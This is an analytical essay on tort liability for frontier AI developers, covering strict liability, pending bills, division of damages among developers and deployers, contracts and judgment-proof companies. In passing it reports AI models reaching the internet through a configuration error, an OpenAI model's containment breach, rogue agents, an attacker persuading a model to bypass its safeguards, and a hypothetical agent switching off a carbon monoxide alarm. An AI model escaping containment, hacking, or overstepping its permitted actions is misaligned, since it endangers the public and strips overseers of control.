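Weil starts from the premise that nobody knows how to make a highly capable model reliably safe. A developer can do all the standard testing and still release a model whose safeguards its own engineers expect to fail. He adds that the resulting harm could be enormous. If both premises hold, a highly significant risk remains after reasonable care. The activity also has to be uncommon, and only a few companies train frontier models.

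Weil also prefers strict liability to negligence on policy grounds, because he expects courts in negligence cases to examine a developer's tests and filters but not its decision to build or release the model at all. Similarly, when a driver hits someone, the court considers whether she was speeding or texting, but not whether she needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger.

The rail yard case is a problem for Weil's first premise. Several of the AI incidents in the summer of 2026, such as the configuration error that let Anthropic's models reach the internet, look preventable. Strong evidence that the developer was careless weakens the argument that care would not have helped. Weil could answer that a fix that is obvious afterwards may have been one of thousands that nobody could have listed in advance. That answer seems right for a model that pursues goals its developer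 never intended, but less convincing for a badly configured network.

Experts also disagree about how large the risk is, as Weil acknowledges. This may matter less than it seems, since a risk can be highly significant even when the harm is unlikely, if that harm would be severe. The risk in the illustrative accident, a 1% yearly chance of $200bn of harm, would probably qualify if a judge believed the estimate.

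The objection about common usage is harder to answer. Using AI is now ordinary. Training a frontier model is not, but the third Restatement's commentary rejects a similar distinction for electricity. Only the utility transmits power, but its wires are everywhere and most people benefit from them, so the activity counts as common. A widely used chatbot looks similar. A model that the developer keeps inside its own laboratory does not, so the doctrine may be best suited to these internal models, which product liability fits worst.

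Calo expects courts to refuse to impose strict liability because AI is valuable. Weil replies that strict liability only discourages a project when the expected harm begins to rival the benefits, and that society should want caution at that point. This argument holds if the developer can charge for most of the benefit its model provides. In the illustrative example, the precaution and the remaining expected harm cost $1.3bn a year, so a developer earning $1bn a year from the model would withdraw it. If other people gained another $2bn a year that the developer could not charge for, withdrawing the model would be a loss to society.

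The last objection is that people other than the developer often do the damage. In the 1980s, courts refused to treat the sale of handguns as abnormally dangerous, partly because the danger lay in what buyers did with them. Weil argues that guns are different because nobody can make one that works for self-defence but not for murder, whereas AI developers can build safeguards against misuse. This is a good reason to make developers responsible for misuse, but it also suggests that care can reduce the risk, which is an argument for negligence rather than strict liability.

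Judges would have to accept several contested steps to extend the doctrine to software. Few seem likely to be the first to do so, given Ramakrishnan's finding that only negligence clearly applies. Most advocates of strict liability therefore look to legislatures.

### When a court cannot see the precaution

The practical case for strict liability is strongest where care is hard to observe. The summary of a model bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), states that "Victims can't prove what they can't see." AI companies make their design, training and safety decisions internally.

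Let d be the chance that a court finds the company negligent after an accident if the company skipped the precaution, and e the chance that a court wrongly finds it negligent if it took the precaution. In the illustrative example, expected harm is $2bn a year without the precaution and $1bn with it. Under negligence, the precaution reduces the company's expected damages by d × $2bn − e × $1bn. Under strict liability, it reduces them by $1bn, regardless of what the court can observe.

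| What the court can see (illustrative figures) | d | e | Yearly saving from the $300m precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, court sees everything | 100% | 0% | $2bn |
| Negligence, court rarely notices the omission | 10% | 0% | $200m |
| Negligence, court cannot tell the difference and sometimes blames the company | 20% | 20% | $200m |
| Negligence, court sees nothing and never blames the company | 0% | 0% | $0 |
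| Strict liability | n/a | n/a | $1bn |

If courts never blame a careful company, the precaution pays for itself under negligence only if they notice its absence more than 15% of the time. These figures depend on victims being able to recover the full $200bn. If they can recover only the $100bn that is not purely financial loss, the threshold rises to 30%. Under strict liability, the precaution would then save the company $500m, which is still more than it costs.

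Negligence liability can also distort which precautions a company chooses. A developer that expects a court to look at its written policies and test reports will spend money on those, and may neglect a less visible measure that works better, such as giving its monitoring staff more time to investigate odd behaviour. Under strict liability, the developer benefits from each precaution according to how much harm it prevents.

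A less drastic remedy is to reverse the burden of proof. In its recommendations to the Senate, Future of Life Institute (2024) proposed strict liability for the most advanced general-purpose systems and a rebuttable presumption of negligence for those just below them. Under this presumption, the developer is liable unless it proves that it took reasonable care. That gives it a reason to take precautions and keep good records of them, but no added reason to take precautions that no court would require.

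Strict liability does not help victims who cannot identify the model that caused the harm.

### One attack under both rules

A witness at a Senate hearing in September 2026 described an AI model that guided an attacker into the control network of a water facility, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. The attack involved more than 2,800 attempts on login credentials. Suppose a later attacker succeeds, using a model available through the developer's ordinary paid service. He persuades the model to bypass its safeguards and changes the chemical dose in the water. Forty residents go to hospital, the water corrodes pipes across the town, and restaurants lose a month of business.

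| Issue | Product liability | Abnormally dangerous activity |
|---|---|---|
| What residents must prove | The model is a product, it had a defect, and the defect caused their injuries | The activity is abnormally dangerous and caused the kind of harm that makes it so |
| Injuries and damaged pipes | Recoverable | Recoverable |
| Restaurants' lost trade | Usually not recoverable | Usually not recoverable |
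| The attacker's crime | A defence if the developer could not have foreseen it | Unsettled |
| Developer met safety standards | Evidence that the design was sound | No defence |
| Same attack by an unreleased model | Probably no claim | Claim possible |

The most important uncertainty is whether a developer would be strictly liable when an attacker deliberately uses its AI to cause harm. The Institute for Law & AI warned senators in 2023 that existing law would not do enough to deter malicious misuse of AI. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, someone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity remains liable when another person's innocent, negligent or reckless conduct unexpectedly triggers the harm, but the rule does not mention deliberate crimes.

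At least one court has gone further. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves broke into an explosives storage site near Anchorage and blew up about 80,000 pounds of explosives, apparently to hide an earlier theft. The blast damaged buildings two miles away. Alaska's supreme court held that the companies responsible for the site were strictly liable, because it was not extraordinary for thieves to destroy the evidence. Residents of the poisoned town could argue that criminal misuse is likewise one of the main reasons a frontier model is dangerous. The developer would reply that it sold a useful service and did not store explosives.

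Residents who sue for a defect must show that a better filter or better training would have stopped this attack. They might succeed, but the next town would have to prove its own case about a different model. Whether frontier development is abnormally dangerous, by contrast, is mainly a question of law. Once a state's highest court held that it is, developers would know before the next accident that they faced strict liability in that state, and could take this into account in their decisions.

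### Where the claims overlap and where one blocks the other

Residents could plead negligence, a product defect and an abnormally dangerous activity in one lawsuit, but they could collect compensation for their injuries only once. If the dangerous-activity claim succeeded, the product claim would add little against the developer. Product liability would still matter to injured users, whom the dangerous-activity rule may exclude, and to anyone suing a business that had built the model into a defective product.

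Developers may try to use each body of law to block claims under the other. Google has already argued that a chatbot is not suitable for product liability. A developer facing a claim of strict liability for a catastrophe could argue that a model is a product, and that sellers of dangerous products are liable only under product law. Courts have accepted a similar argument from gun makers. The two arguments are hard to reconcile, but defendants, like plaintiffs, may plead in the alternative. A statute that labels AI systems as products, as the AI LEAD Act would, could strengthen the second argument unless it expressly preserved other claims.

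Product law does have a limited way to condemn a whole activity. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the AI LEAD Act would let a claimant win by showing that a design is "manifestly unreasonable", without proposing a better design. This could cover a model so dangerous that nobody should have released it. But the bill does not define the phrase, and a plaintiff would still have to convince the court that the model's dangers clearly exceed its value. The bill's ordinary design claim requires a failure to take reasonable care, according to the text on congress.wiki, so it would not solve the problem of hidden precautions.

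### A strict liability bill for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, is a model bill for state legislatures from a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. It declares the development, training and release of frontier models to be an abnormally dangerous activity, which spares victims the argument over the Restatement factors. A developer is then strictly liable if its model causes any of the following:

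- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1bn of property damage

Deaths and injuries count if they come from a single event or add up over twelve months. The poisoned town would not reach the threshold for injuries, but its residents could argue that the attack significantly disrupted critical infrastructure, for which the bill sets no numerical threshold.

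The bill covers developers that have conducted a training run of more than 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. The figure is in square brackets so that a state can change it. The threshold applies to developers, although the institute's summary describes it as applying to models. A frontier model is one that works across at least two domains of human cognition and could cause a catastrophe. A large developer's smaller models can therefore qualify, but a company that has never done a training run that large is not covered, even if its model is equally dangerous. This gap will widen as training becomes more efficient.

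A developer could not defend itself by showing that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design. It also could not rely on contract terms that require arbitration or limit its liability. The bill applies if the harm reaches a resident of the state or if people there can use the model, so a developer could not avoid it by moving its offices out of the state. Weil's worry that developers will relocate to less regulated places applies more to foreign companies, because a state court may struggle to enforce a judgment against a company with no assets in the country.

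The clause on open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download, is less clear. It makes a developer strictly liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes caused by any use or modified version of the model within five years of release. The main rule has neither limit. If the clause replaces that rule, a developer that releases its model openly could face less liability than one that keeps control of it, even though copies may circulate for decades. The clause also refers to a "high-capability" model, a term the bill does not define.

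The bill makes developers liable for "all catastrophic harm" but also does not specify whether that includes purely financial losses, such as a restaurant's lost trade after an attack on the water supply. A judge might well apply the usual rule and exclude such losses. In the illustrative example, the $300m precaution would save the developer $1bn a year if they are included and $500m if they are not, so it would be worth taking either way.

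The thresholds also mean that an accident with no other qualifying harm must kill at least 100 people before the developer is strictly liable for the harm. Negligence and product liability law, which the bill preserves, still apply to smaller accidents. The Future of Life Institute wrote a companion bill for these accidents, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026). It would designate frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, and would list factors for deciding whether a model is defective.

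### Bills about agents that break the law

Two narrower proposals in Congress concern AI agents. Weil warned in October 2026 that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that existing law might hold nobody responsible (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). A careless developer could still be liable for negligence, so the gap is limited to cases where the developer took reasonable care or nobody can prove that it didn't.

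Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act that month. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm from the developers' AI agents (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, which is the essential feature of strict liability. This would give developers a reason to take precautions that courts cannot see.

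The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Chris Murphy, would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to cover hacking by AI agents. According to 葉, an agent's operator would be civilly and criminally liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. The agent's developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that the agent could hack and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison.

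Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley had earlier described the bill as covering reckless design. Recklessness is harder to prove than a failure to take reasonable measures. Under 葉's description, the developer's civil liability is close to negligence. In the Hugging Face case, the dispute would then be about whether OpenAI's containment was reasonable rather than whether anybody intended the break-in. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its models could hack, because it was testing that ability. A developer also gains little from refusing to test, because it is still liable for what it "should have known".

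Because the test is reasonableness, the bill would not by itself solve the problem of precautions hidden from the court. Criminal penalties might still affect managers who would personally pay little of a damages award. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor who testified at the September hearing, wanted Congress to go further. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm proposed letting victims sue developers and deployers when an agent commits a cyberattack, with strict liability for serious injury or death. Strict liability under his proposal would depend on the type of harm rather than its scale, so the forty residents could use it without showing that the attack was a catastrophe.

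### The White House and Anthropic

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Taken literally, that is strict liability, which existing law does not clearly provide. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) notes that few precedents establish how careful AI companies must be or who pays for damage by rogue agents. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On 9 October, his Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force, told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but did not say what would happen if they failed to.

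Relying on existing law means relying mostly on negligence. If courts rarely notice a missing precaution, the administration's approach gives the illustrative developer little reason to spend the $300m. The administration would be more persuasive if it supported a bill that made Bessent's statement true.

In a 2024 letter about SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed, Anthropic described the liability it would accept. The company preferred to deter developers by holding them responsible for actual catastrophes, rather than by enforcing rules before any harm. A developer would share liability if its safety protocol fell short of best practices or relevant standards and this materially contributed to the catastrophe, even if someone else had helped to cause it. This is a form of negligence, but the developer could not argue that a criminal's decision excuses it from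 liability.

Weil objects that best practices may not be good enough, since the letter itself describes AI safety as a young field whose best practices are still a research question. A company that followed them would pay nothing, even if it should have waited to release the model. He also objects to waiting for an actual catastrophe, because the developer may be unable to pay for the damage. He would prefer punitive damages after smaller accidents. The same criticism applies to the ARCH Act's thresholds.

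Anthropic has since become more willing to accept rules in advance. In November 2026 it asked for mandatory checks on AI and delayed training its next model, according to *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026). It had also reportedly given lawmakers a draft bill that would limit government action against advanced models to imminent, catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons (Tech Times UK, *Anthropic's AI Bill*, 2026). If the government could act only in such cases, liability would have to deal with dangers that are serious but not yet imminent.

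### Safe harbours

Meeting a safety standard usually helps a defendant but does not end the case, because a jury in a negligence suit can decide that a reasonable company would have done more than the law required. A safe harbour, by contrast, makes compliance a complete defence.

Illinois's proposed SB 3444, for example, would protect a developer from liability for "critical harms" if the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Critical harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and at least $1bn of property damage. These thresholds closely resemble those in the ARCH Act, but the ARCH Act removes a developer's defence of reasonable care when the harm is about that large, while SB 3444 would give the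 developer protection.

In the illustrative example, a developer covered by SB 3444 could publish its reports, skip the $300m precaution and owe nothing after a $200bn accident, unless a court considered the omission reckless. The bill would encourage disclosure that has some value to regulators and customers. But it would also remove most of a developer's financial reason to act on what it discloses, because the developer would be liable for carelessness only in accidents too small for the bill to cover.

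A 2025 bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis would also give AI developers some protection from civil suits, though NBC News reports that the protection would not cover reckless or wilful misconduct. Her office argued that developers face unbounded legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools. A safe harbour can address that concern without weakening deterrence if its conditions include the precautions that matter, but someone has to identify those precautions and update them as models change. A commentary on SB 1047 from the Institute for Law & AI supported that bill's safety rules but argued for strict liability as well, because a developer that follows every rule can still create a large risk.

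### Federal pre-emption

Congress could also block, or pre-empt, state liability law, either expressly or by passing a law that conflicts with it. The effect on lawsuits depends heavily on the federal statute's wording. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal bar on additional state "requirements" for certain medical devices also barred an injured patient's tort claims. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), it allowed a suit over a boat propeller without a guard. The federal statute in that case displaced any state "law or regulation" on boat safety but preserved common-law liability.

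Trahan and Republican representative Jay Obernolte released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. It would pre-empt state laws on the development of AI models for three years (Axios, *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*, 2026). In exchange, large developers would have to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). A state's ARCH Act would clearly be at risk of pre-emption, because it explicitly regulates AI development. Ordinary negligence suits would be more likely to survive, because negligence law applies to everyone.

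Trahan's two drafts could work together. The June draft would stop states from writing their own rules for development, and the CLAIM Act would create federal liability for agents. If only the June draft became law, states could lose the power to impose strict liability on developers without Congress creating an equivalent. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A duty of care is usually a negligence standard, so a victim who would have relied on a state's strict liability statute could be worse off.

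Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026, the Trump America AI Act, would leave more room for state law. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), the draft would create federal claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty. It would also preserve any "generally applicable law, such as a body of common law". A state court ruling that frontier development is abnormally dangerous might therefore be more likely to survive preemption than the ARCH Act would if a legislature passed it, because the court would be applying a general rule that also covers the use of dynamite.

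## How developers, deployers and users divide the bill

When a released model causes harm, the developer, the business that deployed it and the person who used it may all be liable for the same injury. Axios adds the company whose cloud hosts the model. How much a liable developer pays depends on how the law divides the damages and on whether the others can pay their shares.

### One injury and two companies

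Suppose a small company that manages the heating in office buildings gives the work to an AI agent it has built on a developer's model. The agent wrongly concludes that a carbon monoxide alarm is faulty and switches it off. Gas from a boiler injures a courier who has never dealt with either company. A jury puts her damages at $10m. It assigns 80% of the fault to the small company, the deployer, for letting the agent control alarms unsupervised, and 20% to the developer, whose tests should have shown that the model tends to disable alarms. The deployer is insolvent and uninsured, and its creditors will receive five cents for every dollar it owes.

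Under joint and several liability, each company owes the courier the whole $10m. She can collect it from either company, but only once, so she will claim it from the developer. The developer can then seek contribution, which is repayment by another liable party of whatever the developer paid beyond its own share. It claims $8m from the deployer but receives only $400,000. The developer therefore bears $9.6m, or 96% of the loss, although it was only 20% at fault.

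Under several-only liability, each company owes only its own share. The courier gets $2m from the developer and $400,000 from the bankruptcy, and never recovers the other $7.6m. If the deployer were solvent, both rules would lead to the same result in the end, because they differ in who bears the risk that a wrongdoer cannot pay.

The companies may also have agreed on an indemnity, a promise by one party to pay another's liability. If the deployer had promised to cover everything the developer owed, the developer could claim back all $10m instead of $8m. The extra $2m claim would be worth $100,000 if the deployer were bankrupt.

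| Who finally bears the $10m (illustrative figures) | Developer | Deployer | Courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either rule, solvent deployer | $2m | $8m | $0 |
| Joint and several, insolvent deployer | $9.6m | $0.4m | $0 |
| Several-only, insolvent deployer | $2m | $0.4m | $7.6m |
| Joint and several, solvent deployer indemnifies developer | $0 | $10m | $0 |
| Joint and several, insolvent deployer indemnifies developer | $9.5m | $0.5m | $0 |

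Many states mix the two rules. Some impose joint liability only on a defendant with more than a certain share of the fault, often 50%, which would protect this developer. Others redistribute an insolvent party's share among everyone else at fault, which here means the developer. California applies joint liability to economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but not to pain and suffering. If $6m of the courier's damages were economic, the developer would pay $6.8m. But California courts have held companies in a defective product's chain of distribution jointly liable for all the harm, so whether a model is a product also affects how the companies divide the damages.

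Under several-only liability, each defendant owes only its own share of the damages, so injured bystanders can go partly uncompensated. A Florida case illustrates the risk. In 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance software, hit two people standing beside a parked car, killing one of them. According to *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), the August 2025 verdict was the first in which a US jury held a carmaker liable for an Autopilot crash. The jury put compensatory damages at about $129m and assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. Tesla therefore owed about $43m of the compensation, plus punitive damages. The driver's share was about $86m, far more than most drivers could pay.

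The problem is worse when a criminal is involved, because juries in some states can assign him a share of the fault. Suppose someone attacked a water system with a model's help and a jury assigned him 90% of the fault and the developer 10%. Under several-only liability, the developer would owe only its 10%, and the victims would probably never collect the rest. Under the third Restatement's volume on apportionment (2000), a defendant whose fault was failing to protect people from that particular crime must also pay the criminal's share.

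Developers can fairly object that joint liability might make a company with 1% of the fault pay all the damages. But the developer chose to do business with the deployer, whereas the courier had no say in it. Even if the deployer can't pay, she still has to prove that the developer was liable.

### What the division does to precautions

Suppose that a deployer's agent causes the illustrative $200bn accident, that both companies are strictly liable for all of the harm, and that the developer's share is again 20%. Under several-only liability, the $300m precaution saves the developer $200m a year, a fifth of the reduction in expected harm, so the developer would not take it. Under joint liability with an insolvent deployer, the precaution saves the developer nearly $1bn a year, provided the developer itself can pay. The deployer would usually be insolvent after a catastrophe, because hardly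 any deployer could pay its $160bn share.

Joint liability also gives a developer a reason to care who its customers are. It might require them to carry insurance, or refuse to let AI agents control alarms. Under several-only liability, it can sell to a company with no assets and leave most of the risk with the third parties who might be harmed.

If the deployer could pay its share of the damages, contribution would bring the developer's share back to 20%, and the precaution would again look too expensive to the developer. But the precaution would cut the deployer's expected damages by $800m a year, so the deployer would be willing to pay the developer $300m to take it. This kind of bargain is the best argument for letting companies allocate liability by contract. It is harder to strike when a developer has thousands of customers, each with little to gain and no way to check what the developer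 did.

### How contracts move the loss

In a disclaimer, a company denies responsibility for something altogether. Anthropic, for instance, tells schools in its terms that it is not responsible for third-party features they choose to use. A cap limits a company's liability, often to the fees the customer paid over the previous year. A solvent deployer that had paid the courier $10m and wanted $2m back in contribution might recover only $50,000 under a broadly worded cap.

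An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Arbitrators' decisions are often confidential and set no precedent, so other developers learn as little from them as from settlements.

Developers often ask business customers to indemnify them against claims that arise from misuse, and many promise in return to cover copyright claims over a model's output. 何 (2026) reports in *AI 代理人數據侵權風險轉嫁用戶 新創簽約須關注賠償條款* that some vendors of AI agents have been narrowing that promise. They either exclude training data and model weights or cover only infringement they knew about, which a customer can hardly ever prove. Smaller vendors argue that they cannot promise more because they don't control how the underlying model was trained. 何 advises their customers to ask to be covered by any indemnity the vendor receives from the model's developer.

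Large developers can afford to promise more. Anthropic's share prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, discloses uncapped indemnities, according to Sellers's *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026). Without a cap, what the company owes depends on the size of the claim. Copyright claims alone can be large, and Anthropic has settled one against it for $1.5bn. But an indemnity limited to copyright would not cover a deployer whose agent had injured someone.

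Anthropic has warned that its contractual liability caps might not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over what agents do, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents In IPO Filing*. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) describes an earlier version of the IPO prospectus, which said that customers and users might sue the company over rogue agents. Almazora's *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (2026) reports that the public version also mentions possible claims over how customers use Anthropic's technology. A developer may therefore have to defend itself over its customers' choices.

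An uncapped indemnity for injuries could improve deterrence. If the illustrative developer promised to pay everything its customers owed, the precaution would save it the full $1bn, and no customer would need to check the developer's work. The drawback is moral hazard, because a deployer with a complete indemnity has less reason to supervise its agent. Microsoft's copyright promise for its Copilot assistant partly addresses this problem by covering customers only if they use the built-in safeguards, according to 何. A developer could attach the same condition to an indemnity for injuries.

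### Why the contract does not bind the stranger

None of these terms binds the courier, because she never agreed to them. The developer and the deployer can decide which of them will ultimately pay her damages, but they cannot reduce the damages or force her into arbitration.

American courts once generally held that a manufacturer owed a duty of care only to people who had bought the product from it directly, because it had no contract with anyone else. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court let a motorist sue a carmaker over a collapsed wheel even though he had bought the car from a dealer, and other states followed.

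A victim may already have a contract with the developer. The courier, for example, could have accepted the developer's terms years earlier when opening a chatbot account, and the developer might argue that those terms require arbitration. Disney made a similar argument in 2024, when a man sued over his wife's death after a restaurant meal at its Florida resort. It said he had to go to arbitration because he had once signed up for its streaming service. Disney dropped the argument after a public outcry, so no court ruled on it.

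Users are in a weaker position because they agreed to the terms, though courts can refuse to enforce grossly unfair ones. The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted, presumes that a clause limiting damages for personal injury from consumer goods is unfair. That presumption applies to goods, so a chatbot user again has to argue that a chatbot counts as a good.

### Who could have prevented the harm

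Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for putting a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For a flaw in a model, this is usually the developer, which can fix it once for everyone, whereas each deployer would have to discover the flaw separately and could not retrain the model. The Future of Life Institute complains in *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) that developers nevertheless use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller companies. Lior told Axios that frontier laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with hosts and deployers sharing it when their own choices contribute to the harm.

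Those choices can matter a great deal. Only the heating company knew that its agent could reach the alarms. Haykel describes a Chevrolet dealer that put a barely customised version of ChatGPT on its website in 2023. Users got it to agree to sell a $70,000 car for $1. The dealer could easily have restricted what the chatbot discussed. Haykel also describes a case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a chatbot that had misinformed a grieving customer about discounted fares. The tribunal treated the chatbot's answers like any other information on the airline's website.

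Users usually know less than developers or deployers about how an agent might fail. The Free Press Journal reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, rejected the idea of agents that "break loose" on their own, but also asked whether an innocent user should be held responsible for a result nobody foresaw. After a large accident, holding users liable would do little for victims, because few users could pay the damages.

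Calabresi's principle is harder to apply if the deployer removes a safeguard. Suppose the developer's model normally asks a person to approve risky actions, and the heating company switches this off to save time. The heating company is the obvious company to hold liable, because it could have prevented the injury by leaving the setting on. But it cannot pay, so the threat of liability may not have influenced it much. The developer might also have been able to prevent the injury, by making approval compulsory for alarms or by noticing that thousands of risky actions were going through without approval. Among the companies that can pay, the developer may be the one that could have prevented the injury most cheaply.

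When a developer releases a model's weights, it loses most of its chances to prevent harm. It cannot choose who downloads them, monitor what users do with them or recall the copies, and people can often train the safeguards out of a copy at little cost. From then on, a deployer or cloud host is better placed to prevent an accident. But only the developer could have withheld the weights, and it knew that some people would remove the safeguards. This is a strong reason to hold it liable for dangerous abilities that it found, or should have found, before release, but a weak one when the danger comes mainly from what someone added afterwards. Liability for every altered copy could also stop releases whose benefits exceed their risks, since a developer that gives a model away receives few of those benefits.

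### Two statutory answers

The AI LEAD bill and the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill treat altered models differently. Under the AI LEAD bill, a deployer is liable if it substantially modifies a system without the developer's authorisation or intentionally misuses it, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Under the institute's bill, the developer remains the manufacturer unless someone else alters the model substantially and unforeseeably. The heating company's change could be both unauthorised and easy to foresee. A test based on authorisation encourages developers to use their terms to forbid changes while doing little to prevent them. It also works poorly for open models, because their licences commonly permit modification, so a deployer that removes the safeguards may have been authorised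 to do so.

The institute's bill would void contracts between businesses that shift a frontier developer's liability onto others. Developers, distributors and deployers could be jointly and severally liable, with shares that reflect their contributions to the harm. Many states already void similar promises in construction, where a main contractor might otherwise make subcontractors pay for its own negligence. In the courier's case, voiding the indemnity would cost the developer $2m if the deployer were solvent but only $100,000 if it were bankrupt. The rule therefore mainly protects solvent deployers, and it restores developers' incentive to be careful when selling to them. But it would also stop a large bank, for example, from accepting a risk that it could manage better than the developer.

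The AI LEAD bill's restrictions on user agreements also cover terms that waive rights or limit where people can sue. Congress can restrict arbitration clauses, but states probably cannot, because the Supreme Court has repeatedly held that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides state rules aimed at arbitration. Those rulings could defeat the ARCH Act's ban on relying on arbitration clauses.

The AI LEAD bill also lets a deployer ask the court to dismiss it from a case if the developer is available, solvent and within the court's jurisdiction, unless the deployer is liable for its own conduct. The heating company could not use this provision because it was at fault. The provision still gives businesses a reason to buy models from solvent developers that victims can sue, because a blameless deployer could then be dismissed. But a developer with $20bn of assets counts as solvent when the court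 dismisses the deployer, even if a $200bn judgment later makes it insolvent. Victims could not then collect the shortfall from the deployer unless they could bring it back into the case, as some state laws on blameless retailers allow.

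## Limited liability and the company that cannot pay

A developer with $20bn of assets cannot pay a $200bn judgment, and its shareholders do not have to make up the difference. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) applies the term to anyone who can't pay the damages in full, though some use it only for people with no assets.

Limited liability is one reason damages go unpaid, but a self-employed programmer with $5,000 in the bank may be judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages a court awards) without having it, and a profitable company that has it still pays a small claim in full. In exceptional cases, a court may "pierce the veil" and make shareholders or a parent company pay a company's debts despite limited liability. Bankruptcy is a court process that divides an insolvent company's assets among its creditors, or reduces its debts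 so that it can continue. It begins after the accident, if at all, but a company that knows it could never pay may take less care for years beforehand.

### How much care a company takes when it cannot pay

In Shavell's 1986 model, a strictly liable company that is sure to be sued chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise x + p(x) × min(h, y), where p(x) is the chance of an accident and min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm, h, and the company's assets, y.

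Suppose the developer in the example has $40bn to lose. Its expected loss is $400m a year without the precaution and $200m with it. The precaution would save the company $200m a year but cost $300m, so the company declines it, although society would gain a net $700m a year. A strictly liable company would take the precaution only if it had more than $60bn to lose.

Shavell finds that negligence, which rewards care more sharply, holds up better when assets are limited.

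| Company's assets (illustrative figures) | Yearly saving from the $300m precaution, strict liability | Yearly saving, negligence with a court that sees everything |
|---|---|---|
| $20bn | $100m | $200m |
| $40bn | $200m | $400m |
| $80bn | $400m | $800m |
| $200bn | $1bn | $2bn |

The $40bn company would therefore take the precaution under negligence but not under strict liability. This weakens the case for strict liability, which rests largely on precautions that courts cannot see. But under negligence, the company takes the precaution only if courts notice its absence more than 75% of the time, compared with 15% for a company that could pay in full. Below 75%, the $40bn company would not take the precaution under either rule.

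Shavell assumes that care takes effort rather than money. When care does cost money, strict liability produces more care than negligence, according to *On the Judgment Proof Problem*. One reason is that victims can't collect money the company has already spent on safety, so they bear part of the cost. In the illustrative example, this effect is worth only about $1.5m a year to the company, too little to change its decision under either rule.

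A judgment-proof company may also take on projects that should not go ahead. Shavell's example is a power company with $100m of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of harm. The $40bn developer would release a model worth $500m a year even without taking the precaution, because it counts only $400m of the $2bn in expected harm.

When damages exceed a company's assets, some other gaps in the law no longer affect its decisions. If excluding purely financial losses cuts the recoverable damages from $200bn to $100bn, a company with $40bn in assets still loses $40bn. Doubling the damages wouldn't change its loss either. The exclusion still matters to victims because it determines how many of them share the $40bn.

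Limited liability also leaves a company with some reason to prevent accidents that would bankrupt it, but very little reason to limit the damage from them. Suppose a system for shutting a model down quickly and warning hospitals and banks would halve the harm from an accident without making one less likely. The system would save society $1bn a year but save the $40bn company nothing, because a $100bn accident would still bankrupt it.

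### Moving assets out of reach

A business can reduce what victims can collect by dividing its assets among separate companies. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi owner had split his business into ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance required by law. A pedestrian hit by one of the cabs sued him personally. New York's highest court held that the minimal insurance and the division into small companies were not enough to make him personally liable.

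An AI developer could do much the same by moving its riskiest research, with the same model and staff, to a subsidiary with $5bn of assets. If victims could recover damages only from the subsidiary, the $300m precaution would save the group $25m a year.

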